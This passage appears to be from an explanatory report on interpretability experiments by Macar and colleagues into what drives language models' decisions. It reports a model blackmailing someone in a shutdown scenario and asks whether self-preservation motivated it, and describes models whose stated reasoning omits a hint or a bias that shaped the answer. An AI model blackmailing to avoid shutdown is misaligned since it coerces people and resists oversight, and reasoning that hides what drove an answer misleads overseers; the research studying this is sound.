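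Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not treat it as definitive evidence that self-preservation did not motivate the blackmail. Removing a sentence does not remove the consideration it expresses. The emails about the shutdown were still in the prompt, along with an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's ability to pursue its goals. A motive could therefore affect the decision even if the sentence stating it had no effect.

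A related experiment inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into a model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand or copied from other reasoning had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Repeating the experiment at random positions, as a control, gave the same pattern. This is also a reason for caution about assigning a model an answer and asking it for an explanation. If the model would almost always approve the application, an assigned refusal may be as foreign to it as the handwritten or copied sentences were.

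An unmentioned factor can also affect an answer through the reasons that the model states. Macar and colleagues gave a small version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied increasingly long openings of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, adding one sentence at a time, and sampled 100 continuations of each. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced which considerations came up, and those considerations affected the answer even when the hint was absent.

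The résumé study by Macar and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On average, differences in which considerations appeared accounted for 77.5% of the difference in interview decisions between a Black woman and a White man, although the effect was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. This figure is weaker evidence of causation because it comes from a regression rather than resampling. Before grouping the sentences, they replaced names and pronouns with neutral words so that repeating the edited words would not create a difference. If the employer affects a rental decision in this way, it makes concerns about job history more likely, and those concerns lead to the refusal. An explanation that cites job history would then be accurate about what led to the refusal but would omit the employer that prompted the concern.
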